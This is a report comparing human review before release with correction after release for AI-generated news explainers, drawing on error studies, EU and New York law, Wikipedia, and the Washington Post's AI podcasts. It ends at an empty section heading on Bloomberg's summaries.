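# Correcting AI-generated explainers after release, or having people review them before

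## What is being compared

AI systems now write much of what people read to inform themselves, including news summaries, answers to questions about current events, overviews of scientific papers, and reference pages. Some of it is wrong. A publisher can have a person check each piece before release, or release it and correct errors found later. Most publishers do some of both, and the debate is about how much human checking a piece needs before release.

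The argument matters more as the volume of AI-generated text grows. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences, 10% of respondents worldwide said they use AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that AI had written all or part of about 9% of new articles, and that this was rarely disclosed.

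### One error, two paths

In April 2026 the New York Times ran an article about Canadian prime minister Mark Carney securing a majority government. The paper's Canada bureau chief quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying that the members who had left his party for Carney's were "turncoats" and should resign their seats that night. Cyca (2026) reports in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* that the bureau chief had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotes transcribed from it. Poilievre never said the "turncoats" line, which was the tool's own summary of his views.

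An editor could easily have caught the quote before publication by listening to the video, finding that the line wasn't there, and asking the reporter for a real one. The article would have come out somewhat later, on a busy news night, and readers would never have known about the error. Nobody outside the newsroom could have counted it either, which is one reason good review is so difficult to measure. The newspaper's policy requires editors to review anything its staff produce with generative AI, but the public record doesn't show whether an editor read the quote and let it through or nobody checked it.

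Instead, the article appeared on 14 April, on the web and, according to the blog post *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, on page A7 of the printed paper. The next day a reader named Iris, who had gone through Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the quote, replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky. Sixteen days later, on 1 May, the paper replaced the quote with a real and much milder one from an April speech and added a note at the foot of the web article. In the note, which the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, the paper admitted that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." A spokesperson said the correction was delayed because the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly.

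Cyca thinks most people who would ever see the article had read the false version by then, and will probably never find out that it was false. Cyca gives no readership figures, so this is a guess, but it is plausible for a story about a single night's politics.

### What goes wrong in AI explainers

In this report, an *explainer* is a piece in any medium made to inform an audience about a subject, such as a long article, a podcast or a three-line summary. Some AI explainers pass through a newsroom. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that the outlet tried out 150-word AI-written news summaries, with guardrails, until an error got past the guardrails. Other explainers are chatbot answers, which the system composes on the spot for one person, with no editor able to read them first.

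The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, has the most detailed catalogue of what goes wrong. It draws on journalists' reviews of more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. The plainest errors are invented quotes. A Perplexity answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors contained made-up statements from the union and the city council, one of them under the heading "Key quotes". Altered quotes are subtler. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had said of American tariffs that "It's a very stupid thing to do", which ChatGPT changed to "stupid trade war". Several news outlets had already reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, so the mistake probably started with people.

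AI answers also make ordinary mistakes with dates and figures. A Copilot answer described a vaccine trial as under way, based on a BBC page from 2006. A ChatGPT answer gave the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe" as seven, which was the count for the UK alone. Another ChatGPT answer reported that climate change had intensified 25 out of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, but according to the same source only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to judge, so the relevant proportion is 25 out of 29.

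Another error is misattribution. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, although the article it cited had the right name. A variant that particularly bothers broadcasters is presenting a source's view as the publisher's own. For example, a Gemini answer listed SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, among Viktor Orbán's critics, when SVT had only reported what critics thought.

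Hardly any of these errors look wrong. An editor who reads the draft only for sense will miss most of them, and has to check the source to catch more. Other errors appear only after release, when the facts change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its paper on 22 of those questions, reports that many of the answers were accurate but some presented an old rule or figure as current. A fixed reference page can also go out of date. A sentence that is true on the day of release can be false a month later, and review before release can't catch that.

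### How often it happens

The newest large measurement is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers had the AI features of three web browsers each summarize 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, which produced 41,331 summaries. A language model then compared each sentence of every summary with the original article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

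When the researchers read 90 of the summaries closely, they found little outright fabrication but a lot of loose paraphrase and added background. Those summaries had 880 sentences, or nearly ten each. If that length is typical, a 2.5% contradiction rate means about one contradicted sentence in every four summaries. The measure doesn't catch mistakes that a summary repeats from the article, and it can miss the omission of the most important fact.

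Journalists who graded whole answers reported figures that sound much worse. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), staff at 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants. They found a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in those quotes. But the answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants were improving quickly. In the BBC's part of the testing, the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

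Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reporting. The chatbots averaged 88.1% on multiple choice, and the best reached 95.6%. On a smaller set of questions asked both with and without answer options, scores were 16–17% lower on average without the options.

The figures differ partly because some studies count sentences while others count answers or quiz questions, and partly because people disagree about what an error is. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, domain experts judged whether individual claims were factual. Their agreement was 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They mostly saw the same facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. The study's AI judges also tended to reject claims that the experts accepted. If the model that graded the browser summaries had the same tendency, the true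 share of bad sentences is a bit lower than 17%. For ordinary news summaries in 2026, a reasonable working figure is about one flat contradiction in every four summaries, plus a larger amount of imprecision that is harder to define.

### Review, correction and the quieter fixes

*Pre-release review* is a person's check of a piece's substance before the audience can see it, with the power to change or stop it. A spelling check doesn't qualify, and neither does general supervision of the system that writes the pieces. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) describes a case from that year involving the publisher Elsevier. Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student, had published a paper on radioactive particles at a former British atomic test site. Months later, Williams-Hoffman found an AI-written question-and-answer section under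 the abstract that gave the study's number of measurements as three instead of 51. Elsevier replied that it tested such tools "with human oversight", and that it had labelled the text as AI-generated and given readers links to verify it. Even if all of that is true, nobody with the power to stop this text seems to have compared it with the paper.

Review also affects publishers' legal duties in the EU. *AI Transparency in European News Media* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026) describes a rule in the EU's AI Act, in effect since 2 August 2026, that requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text released to inform the public. Publishers are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds *editorial responsibility* for it, meaning a named person or body is legally responsible for what is published.

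A *correction*, which journals often call an erratum, is a published notice that identifies an error in a released piece and gives the right information. The Times note on Poilievre is an example. A *retraction* withdraws the whole piece, or its main finding, as unreliable. Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* reports that in October 2026 the Washington Sun replaced at least one article entirely with an editor's note because of improper AI use. News outlets sometimes withdraw a piece without first finding a false statement in it. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) records that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in the editing, against house rules.

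A *silent edit* changes a released piece without any notice that something was wrong. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes one that the Sacramento Bee made in spring 2026, in an article that its owner's AI tool had rewritten from the staff's reporting. The article concerned sexual assault allegations against a politician, and one sentence merged the experiences of different women. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the rewrite, as company policy required, and missed the error. After someone noticed it, the paper deleted the line and published no correction. A company executive described the change as a fix to an unclear attribution. Silent edits are attractive because whoever makes them also decides whether there was an error. Elsevier's case ended in a similar way. After several weeks and many messages, the publisher fixed the number,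 then deleted the whole section without telling Williams-Hoffman.

### How newspapers and journals came to do both

Newspapers reviewed copy long before they corrected it in any regular way. Editors had always read for sense and libel before printing, and fact-checking became a separate job in the early twentieth century. The New York World opened a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play in 1913 to look into complaints. Time magazine had researchers checking its writers from the 1920s, and The New Yorker built up its checking department after publishing an error-ridden profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay in 1927. A weekly has time for such checking, but a daily with only a few hours to spare mostly doesn't, so dailies relied on editors and on corrections, which for decades they printed wherever there was room. In 1972 the New York Times gave its corrections a fixed place, and other American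 papers followed. The web later made it possible to change an article after release, with or without telling anyone.

Scientific journals were slow to adopt outside review before publication. Henry Oldenburg, who started the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, largely chose the contents himself. The Society gave that job to a committee in 1752 and began to ask for written referees' reports in the 1830s, but *Nature* didn't make outside review a firm requirement until 1973. Retraction is older than that requirement. In 1756 the electrical experimenter Benjamin Wilson used the *Transactions* to take back an earlier opinion. But readers had no dependable way to hear about such notices, and the US National Library of Medicine began to flag retracted papers in its index only in the 1980s. Journals need both review and retraction because referees read the manuscript but seldom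 rerun the experiment, and some errors show up only when other people try to build on the work.

### From an error to a false belief

The *catch rate* is the share of errors in a draft that review finds and removes before release. The *correction rate* is the share of released errors that anyone ever finds and publicly corrects. Finding a released error can be a matter of luck. Iris happened to look up some speeches. Tobitt reports that the Mississippi Free Press discovered it had run an AI-written column by a fake author when the name on the invoice didn't match.

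How many people see an error before it is fixed depends on how quickly the fix comes and how readership is spread over time. A news article gets most of its readers in the first days, so a correction after two weeks protects few of them. People consult a reference page for years, so even a slow fix spares most of its eventual audience. Of the people who saw the error, the share who later see the correction is called the *correction reach*. False information can still influence their reasoning after they have read that it was false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*.

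For the Poilievre quote, the early steps in this chain are on record. Review did not catch the error, one reader found it within a day, and the fix came 17 days after publication. We don't know how many people read the false quote, how many of them came back to the note, or what they now think Poilievre said. This information is usually missing, so estimates for the later steps have to come from research on other corrections. Each step applies only to what the previous one left over, so the quantities multiply, and a formula can put both practices on one scale. The formula also has to include the hours review takes, the delay, and the explainers that never appear because nobody had time to check them.

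People who have thought about this tend to take one of three positions. Some would have a person check the substance of every AI explainer before release. Others would release explainers first, then focus on finding errors quickly and correcting them openly. Bloomberg's AI-written article summaries are probably the best-known test of this approach. The rest would reserve human review for explainers where an error could do serious or lasting harm, and release the others with machine checks and a working corrections process.

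## The case for human review before release

The simplest argument for pre-release review is that an error stopped before release misleads nobody. Nobody has to find it later or get a correction to readers, and no reader goes on half-believing it. If a New York Times editor had played the video of Poilievre's speech before the article ran, it wouldn't have mattered how often the reporter used Bluesky.

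Corrections also can't repair every mistake, such as revealing a confidential source's name. Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, argues in Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that language models work with probabilities and can't tell fact from fiction. He adds that they have difficulty with duties such as minimizing harm and protecting a source's privacy.

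People who favour review also want someone to be responsible for the text. That gives an editor a reason to read a summary carefully, and readers who spot a mistake know whom to tell. Patricia Fahy, a New York state senator, described a story with nobody responsible for it in a debate covered by the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Soon after Fahy introduced a bill on AI in the news in July 2025, a website announced that it had passed. Fahy said the story was very clearly AI-written, and the site listed no directors and gave no source. Anyone checking the legislature's website could have seen within a minute that the bill was still in committee.

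Supporters of review argue that a check can take little work if the right person does it. They are responding to the common objection that nobody has the resources to check everything.

### What a check costs

The best evidence that checking takes little work comes from Norway. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations what it takes to have people check AI output. None of them had measured it, but Jan Stian Vold, development editor of the regional daily Bergens Tidende, gave estimates. The newspaper's reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day. For now, the newspaper doesn't let AI write those stories, but AI does write a short version of the finished story, which the reporter and then an editor check.

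Vold estimates that reporters can check the AI summary of their own story in a few seconds to two minutes. The editor's check takes another minute or two. Writing the summary by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. Vold guesses that about one AI summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. Hallucinations "almost never" appear, and as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

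On those numbers, the two checks together take one to four minutes per summary, or about 15 to 80 minutes of staff time a day for the whole paper, which most newsrooms could spare. This is probably still quicker than writing the summaries by hand, since an editor would presumably review those too. But if one summary in ten needs a fix, staff spend 10 to 40 minutes checking for each fix, and most of those fixes don't correct anything false. If false statements are as rare as Vold says, it could take many hours of checking to catch one.

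These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner says they aren't measurements. He also discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre he directs. The bigger problem is that Vold can only count the mistakes somebody noticed, and a few seconds is hardly enough to read a summary, let alone compare it with the article. If reporters were approving summaries at a glance, fixes would be rare and hallucinations would seem rare, however many there were.

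The low figure may still be right. Summarizing a single finished story is easy for a current model, and the story's writer may notice a wrong fact immediately. The figure is much lower than the working figure from American browser summaries, about one flat contradiction in every four summaries, but those summaries had nearly ten sentences each, so length might explain part of the gap. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations were "surprisingly common", but was talking about AI-generated content in general. Schibsted keeps a person in the loop as a firm principle, even at its largest paper, VG, where a second AI model screens the first one's suggestions before a journalist sees them.

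Trattner argues that the check takes little time because the reporter already knows what a right answer looks like. In offices, the person checking often doesn't. Trattner cites a survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees who use AI, in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. In another survey, of 1,150 American employees, people reported needing nearly two hours to deal with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Trattner's explanation seems right, although the comparison is loose because both surveys rely on self-reported times and cover longer documents than a news summary.

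Review may take less time when the reviewer already knows the material. Elsevier could have sent its AI-written questions and answers to Williams-Hoffman, who would have seen at a glance that the study had 51 measurements, not three. A newspaper that summarizes its own reporting also has people who know the material. But a publisher that has AI write a reference page on bird flu may employ nobody who knows the subject. Its reviewer would have to compare the page with each source, which is the slow part of fact-checking, so the minutes that review took at Bergens Tidende aren't a good estimate for this work. Even reviewers who know the story can miss errors, as the Sacramento Bee's reporters did when they overlooked the merged sentence in a rewrite of their own work.

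### The EU's choice between a label and a review

EU law favours human review but does not require it. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they did so, unless the text has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher can therefore release unreviewed text if it discloses the use of AI.

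The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the details. The Commission published them on 20 July, two weeks before the rule took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But the Commission wrote them for the national authorities that enforce the rule, so publishers have good reason to follow them.

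A publisher would first check whether the text counts as published, meaning that a fairly large, open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. An internal memo or a message to a small private group doesn't count. The text must also be meant to inform people, which the Commission takes to mean communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Finally, it must deal with a matter of public interest, which the Commission interprets broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety, and any scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. Covered texts include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and an AI-altered passage in a lifestyle article about diets and disease, but not a fantasy novel.

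The rule in Article 50(4) doesn't cover chatbot answers, so a chatbot's provider gains nothing under it by having a person check them. The Commission gives the example of a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user and only that user can see, which it doesn't regard as text published to inform the public. A separate part of Article 50 requires the provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

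Leaving chatbots out makes practical sense, since no editor could read each answer before the user does, but the result is odd. A newspaper that puts a faulty three-line summary on its website must either have a person check it or add a label, while a chatbot can give the same summary to a million people, one at a time, without the rule applying. The gap is large, because one in ten people in the Reuters Institute's survey use chatbots for news.

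A newspaper that wants to leave off the label must first meet the review condition. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control also qualifies, meaning that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It isn't enough to check the spelling, have an editorial policy, approve text without really engaging with it, or leave the review to software. For example, the Commission says a publisher must use the label if one AI system writes its articles, another reviews and edits them, and a human editor gives them only a superficial grammar check.

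The standard is demanding as written. Elsevier's "human oversight" of its summary tool would almost certainly fail it, although Elsevier had labelled the text and so wouldn't have needed the exemption. It's harder to say how a regulator would judge a reporter who approves a summary in a few seconds, because she could be giving it a cursory look or using her expertise to confirm what she already knows. The Commission also lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes, so an authority may never ask how long the review took.

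The other condition is editorial responsibility, which has to cover both the review and the publication. The Commission wants the identity and contact details of whoever holds it to be easy to find. That can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. This is weaker than what many supporters of review have in mind, because a company can be responsible for thousands of summaries without any particular editor being responsible for one. But contact details that are easy to find also help after release, because readers can use them to report errors. Iris had to report the false Poilievre quote by replying to a social media post.

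The exemption can also lapse. If a publisher uses AI to modify, add to or reword a text after an editor has approved it, the Commission treats the result as AI-generated again, and any substantive change voids the exemption. Suppose an editor approves an explainer on vaccination rules, but the rules change a month later and an AI system rewrites the affected paragraph without human review. The publisher now has to label the page or, presumably, have a person check the new paragraph. This wouldn't be necessary if an editor had written the correction by hand, or probably if the AI system had only fixed a comma.

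The rule therefore makes automatic correction harder for publishers that had a person review the text, while those that labelled everything from the start can let AI correct their pages at any time. The Commission's position is defensible because an AI correction can also be wrong, and readers would otherwise assume an editor had approved it. But on a page where the facts change often, waiting for a person to review each correction leaves errors up longer.

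The exemption applies whether or not the text is accurate. If the Sacramento Bee's rewrite had appeared in the EU, the reporters' review would probably have exempted it from the label, and readers would have seen the merged sentence with no sign that AI had written it. How much readers can infer from a missing label therefore depends on how good the average review is.

### New York's retreat from compulsory review

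Fahy's bill, the New York FAIR News Act, at first went further than the EU. The original text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), would have required human review before publication for news content created "in whole or in material part" by generative AI. The reviewer had to be a worker with the authority to approve, deny or modify the content. Most of this content would also have needed a label, because review didn't remove that duty. The draft set no standard for the review, so a worker could apparently have complied by approving everything without checking any facts.

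The same draft barred news companies from using AI to displace staff or cut their hours, and from having AI trained on journalists' work without their consent. It also required employers to protect confidential sources from AI tools. The bill still required human review on 2 February 2026, when Fahy and Assemblywoman Nily Rozic promoted it in the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026).

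The amended version of the bill that the New York State Senate printed on 28 May kept the labelling rule but dropped human review, the job protections and the safeguards for sources. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* lists a further version, S8451-B, on 1 June. The Senate passed it 53–7 on 4 June, and the Assembly passed it 130–1 the next day.

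Press accounts disagreed about what had passed. Manfredi (2026), in *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, reported a disclosure rule, but the local news site Hoodline (2026) said a person "with editorial control" would still have to review AI content before publication. Fahy and Rozic had used nearly the same words in their February press release, so Hoodline's version probably goes back to the earlier bill. A reviewer would catch this kind of error only by opening the current text.

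New York State Senate bill S8451-B requires a conspicuous label at the top of any news content that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, or a spoken notice at the start of audio. Content that is eligible for copyright registration needs no label. The bill does not require anyone to review the content. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction against violations, and the court can impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

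New York would exempt publishers from labeling AI text if they rewrite it enough to copyright it, whereas the EU exempts them for checking it. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) explains that federal guidance allows copyright in works containing AI-generated material if they reflect enough human authorship, which officials decide case by case. Under New York's rule, an editor who rewrites half of an AI draft might therefore remove the need for a label, even if the rewriting adds mistakes, while an editor who spends an hour confirming every fact and changes nothing would still need one, having probably authored nothing.

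Fahy and Rozic didn't explain the change when the bill passed. Their joint announcement with the unions, *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (Writers Guild of America East, 2026), calls the final version "legally sound", which may suggest they were worried about a court challenge.

### The dispute over the bill

The unions backed the bill both with and without compulsory review. The Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) lists several national unions along with unionized newsrooms at ABC News, CBS News, The Atlantic and Fortune. Their main argument is about enforcement. Most large news organisations already have rules on AI, but Schleuss points out that they can change those rules at will and nobody can make them comply. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, said in February that media executives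 think they can escape accountability by bypassing the standards journalists follow. She called the weaker bill that passed a "first legislative step".

The unions are also protecting jobs, and the bill's sponsors were open about it. Even the final text declares that the government has a strong interest in preserving human news work. The unions may still be right about accuracy, but their support is weak evidence that review works, because a rule that guarantees work for reviewers would appeal to a union even if the reviewers caught very few errors.

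Opponents mostly argue from the First Amendment. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told Ethics and Journalism that the state would be forcing news organisations to label their work with the government's preferred message. Courts give commercial speech such as advertising less protection, so New York's existing law on AI-generated performers in advertisements is a poor precedent. Rottman also worries that a court could use an injunction to halt publication. The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that the attorney general could examine any newsroom to see whether a story needed a label. The free-speech group FIRE thinks this might discourage reporting that criticises the officials who enforce the law.

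A more practical complaint is that the meaning of "substantially" is unclear. Hilke Schellman, who teaches journalism at New York University, asked whether using AI to polish grammar would be fine but using it for research would not. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, expects cautious editors to label everything or stop using AI. It says small newsrooms would suffer most because they depend on AI for tasks such as transcribing interviews and can't afford lawyers to decide the question for each story.

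Lawmakers could fix the vagueness by redrafting. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, and it would have applied more strongly to the original bill. R Street cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the 1974 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had attacked. If a state can't tell an editor to print a reply, it's difficult to see how it could tell an editor who must read an article before it runs. The EU's approach would be less of a problem here because a publisher can always choose the label, although Rottman's objection to compulsory labels would remain.

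Large newsrooms with unions and lawyers would comply with a review requirement, but most of them already have editors read what they publish. The anonymous website that announced the passage of Fahy's bill would very likely ignore the requirement, so compulsory review would have the least effect on publishers that do little checking. Rottman would rather leave the matter to union contracts, which have produced the strongest limits on AI in newsrooms over the past two years. Contracts avoid the constitutional problem, but they don't cover newsrooms without a union.

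Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill. The advocacy group NYPIRG counted it among 388 undecided bills on 4 November in *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), and in early December it still appeared to be awaiting her decision. In June the Post-Journal thought Hochul was likely to sign because she had approved the advertising law six months earlier.

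In her latest decision on AI, however, Hochul vetoed a bill in November that would have made AI platforms warn users about possible inaccuracies (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She called its approach "inflexible" and said it might present constitutional problems. That bill covered all generative AI, including art and fiction, so her reasoning doesn't fully apply to a law about news. If she signs the FAIR News Act, it takes effect 60 days later. Either way, New York publishers will still be free to release AI text that nobody has checked.

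## The case for releasing first and correcting

Some AI explainers couldn't exist if a person had to check each one first. Suppose an app makes a different eight-minute news podcast for each of its 100,000 daily listeners. Just listening to every episode once would take about 1,700 editors a full working day.

Holding an explainer back for review doesn't necessarily protect people from errors, because they may ask a chatbot instead, and chatbots make mistakes too. Delay can also make an explainer less useful. A page about a new vaccination rule, for example, is most useful on the day the rule changes, when many people still follow the old one.

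A published explainer also has far more readers than a draft, and some of them know things the editor doesn't. If each reader has a probability *p* of noticing and reporting an error, the chance that at least one of *N* readers reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose one reader in 10,000 would report a certain error. With 50,000 readers, the chance of a report is over 99%, which few reviewers could match. But on average about 10,000 people would read the error before anyone reported it. And if the error is so plausible that hardly anyone questions it, *p* is close to zero and a large audience doesn't help much.

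Once someone reports an error in a digital text, the publisher can fix it for all later readers. If a reference page attracts new readers at a steady rate for five years and the publisher fixes an error a month after release, fewer than 2% of those readers see the error.

These are good arguments, but they mostly apply to different kinds of explainers. A personalised podcast has only one listener, so it has no crowd to find its errors. A news summary may have many readers, but most will have read it before anyone corrects it. A popular reference page has readers who can find errors and later readers who will see the corrections, but its release could usually have waited a day for review.

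### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the main precedent for publishing first. Its founders, Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger, had earlier run Nupedia, an encyclopedia whose articles had to pass a seven-step expert review before publication. Nupedia finished about two dozen articles in three years. Wikipedia, which they started in 2001, let anyone publish immediately and had about 20,000 articles within a year. Changes to most pages still go live at once, and the software keeps every earlier version, so undoing a bad change takes seconds.

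How long an error lasts depends on how obvious it is. In 2007 Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated that Wikipedia editors repaired 42% of damage to articles so fast that probably nobody had seen it. Much of that damage was vandalism, which anyone can recognise. The philosopher P. D. Magnus tested subtler errors by planting 36 plausible falsehoods in articles about philosophers. Editors removed between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. A few errors last much longer. In 2005 the article on the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for more than four months.

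Both studies are old, and software now removes a lot of obvious vandalism almost immediately. But the errors in AI explainers are more like the ones Magnus planted, because they look like ordinary facts. The 42% figure is a share of the damage that somebody eventually repaired, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Wikipedia doesn't alert people who read the false version, and most readers never open the page's public history, where they could find the fix.

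In March 2026, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia decided to keep AI-written text out. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates the policy to 20 March and quotes a complaint that "editors were being overwhelmed" by problems with language models. The vote was 40 to 2, according to the Australian Computer Society. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an earlier guideline had only barred people from generating new articles from scratch. The new one also covers existing articles.

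Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the policy's two exceptions. Editors may use a language model to translate an article from another language. They may also accept a model's basic copyedits to their own writing after human review, if the model adds no content. According to the policy, a model can change the meaning when copyediting, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. The Sacramento Bee's AI rewrite made a similar error when it merged the experiences of different women.

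Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated articles won't be easy to enforce. *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* (heise) notes that some people naturally write like a language model, so under the policy editors shouldn't reject text on style alone. They have to check whether it complies with Wikipedia's content policies, which takes time.

Publishing first worked for Wikipedia partly because a plausible paragraph used to take longer to write than to check. A language model can write one in seconds, but checking it takes as long as before. This seriously weakens Wikipedia as a precedent for releasing AI text before review. However, Wikipedia's volunteers couldn't control how fast strangers pasted in text, while a newspaper that runs its own AI system can slow it down or switch it off.

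### The Washington Post's podcasts

On 10 December 2025, The Washington Post announced Your Personal Podcast, an audio news briefing in its mobile app. The briefing is based on what the listener has been reading, and the listener can choose topics, lengths and synthetic hosts. Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, told NPR that one language model turns a Post article into a short script, a second model checks the script for accuracy, and an artificial voice reads the combined scripts.

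Andrew Deck, who covers AI and journalism for Harvard's Nieman Lab, told Chappell (2025) in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* that tailoring a podcast to one person was arguably beyond what any team could do by hand. The Post could check quality without an editor for each episode. Its product team built an algorithm that scored factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging the podcast was, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*.

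People at the Post also tested the scripts before launch. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that in three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of scripts fell short of its standards. Testers from the newsroom marked each script as publishable or not, and the company had told them to fail any they had doubts about, because it wanted as full a list of problems as possible. The share with a serious error was therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower. But even if only one failed script in ten had an invented quote, that would be 7–8% of all scripts.

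The internal review concluded that further small changes to the model's prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk. The product team still recommended releasing the podcast. It said it would "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom and label the podcast as a work in progress that could contain errors.

Washington Post staff began finding mistakes in the paper's AI-generated podcasts within two days of release. Some were just mispronunciations, but others were worse. Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that the podcasts misattributed quotes, made some up, and presented a source's opinion as the paper's own position.

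Karen Pensiero, the Post's head of standards, told colleagues the errors were "frustrating for all of us". One editor wrote on the paper's internal chat that it was "truly astonishing" that the launch had gone ahead. The White House had just put up a website attacking journalists, including for stories that had been corrected, and the editor wanted the podcast withdrawn immediately. The staff union pointed out that the Post corrects errors in its articles, and asked why it should support technology held to a "different, lower standard".

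The company defended the podcast as a beta, a test version open to the public. A spokesperson told Tani that digital products go through design, development and a beta, and launch fully only if customers like them. Some on the product team saw the errors as a normal part of that process. A senior product manager at a rival news organisation also thought the experiment was justified, because personalisation is one of users' most common requests.

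A beta is a sensible way to find bugs that users will notice, such as crashes. But someone who hears an invented quote in a fluent voice has no reason to doubt it, and no one else may hear that episode. The app advised people to "verify information" against the source articles, but someone listening while driving can't do that, and someone with time to read the articles has little need for the podcast.

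The plan to iterate was also odd because a review had already found that small prompt changes wouldn't help. Larger changes or a better model might have. Models have improved a lot since December 2025, so the same tool could well make far fewer errors today. But the Post could have waited for a better model without giving subscribers the bad scripts first.

Personalisation makes corrections easier to deliver. A newspaper can't tell who read a false quote in print, but an app could keep a record of what it played to whom. The Post could then send a correction only to the people who heard an error, though someone would still have to find the error first.

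Editors might be able to check this material. If the system writes one script per article and reuses it for every listener, an editor would only have to check that script. There would be more scripts if each choice of length or host needed its own version, but the number would still depend on how much the Post publishes rather than on how many people listen. An editor wouldn't hear how the finished episode fits together, but most of the reported errors were the kind that would show up in a single script.

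The podcast still seems to be running. *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences* (McQuarrie, 2026) described it in June as available to registered users of the app. This is weak evidence, because the article relies on the Post's help page and Digiday's coverage of the launch. It also gives no error rate, so we don't know whether iterating reduced the errors.

Demand for such podcasts is also uncertain. Tani cites Inception Point, a company credited with 200,000 AI-generated episodes and 400,000 subscribers, as a sign that an audience exists. But Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's chief executive suggested some of the venture may have been a publicity stunt.

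### Bloomberg's summaries

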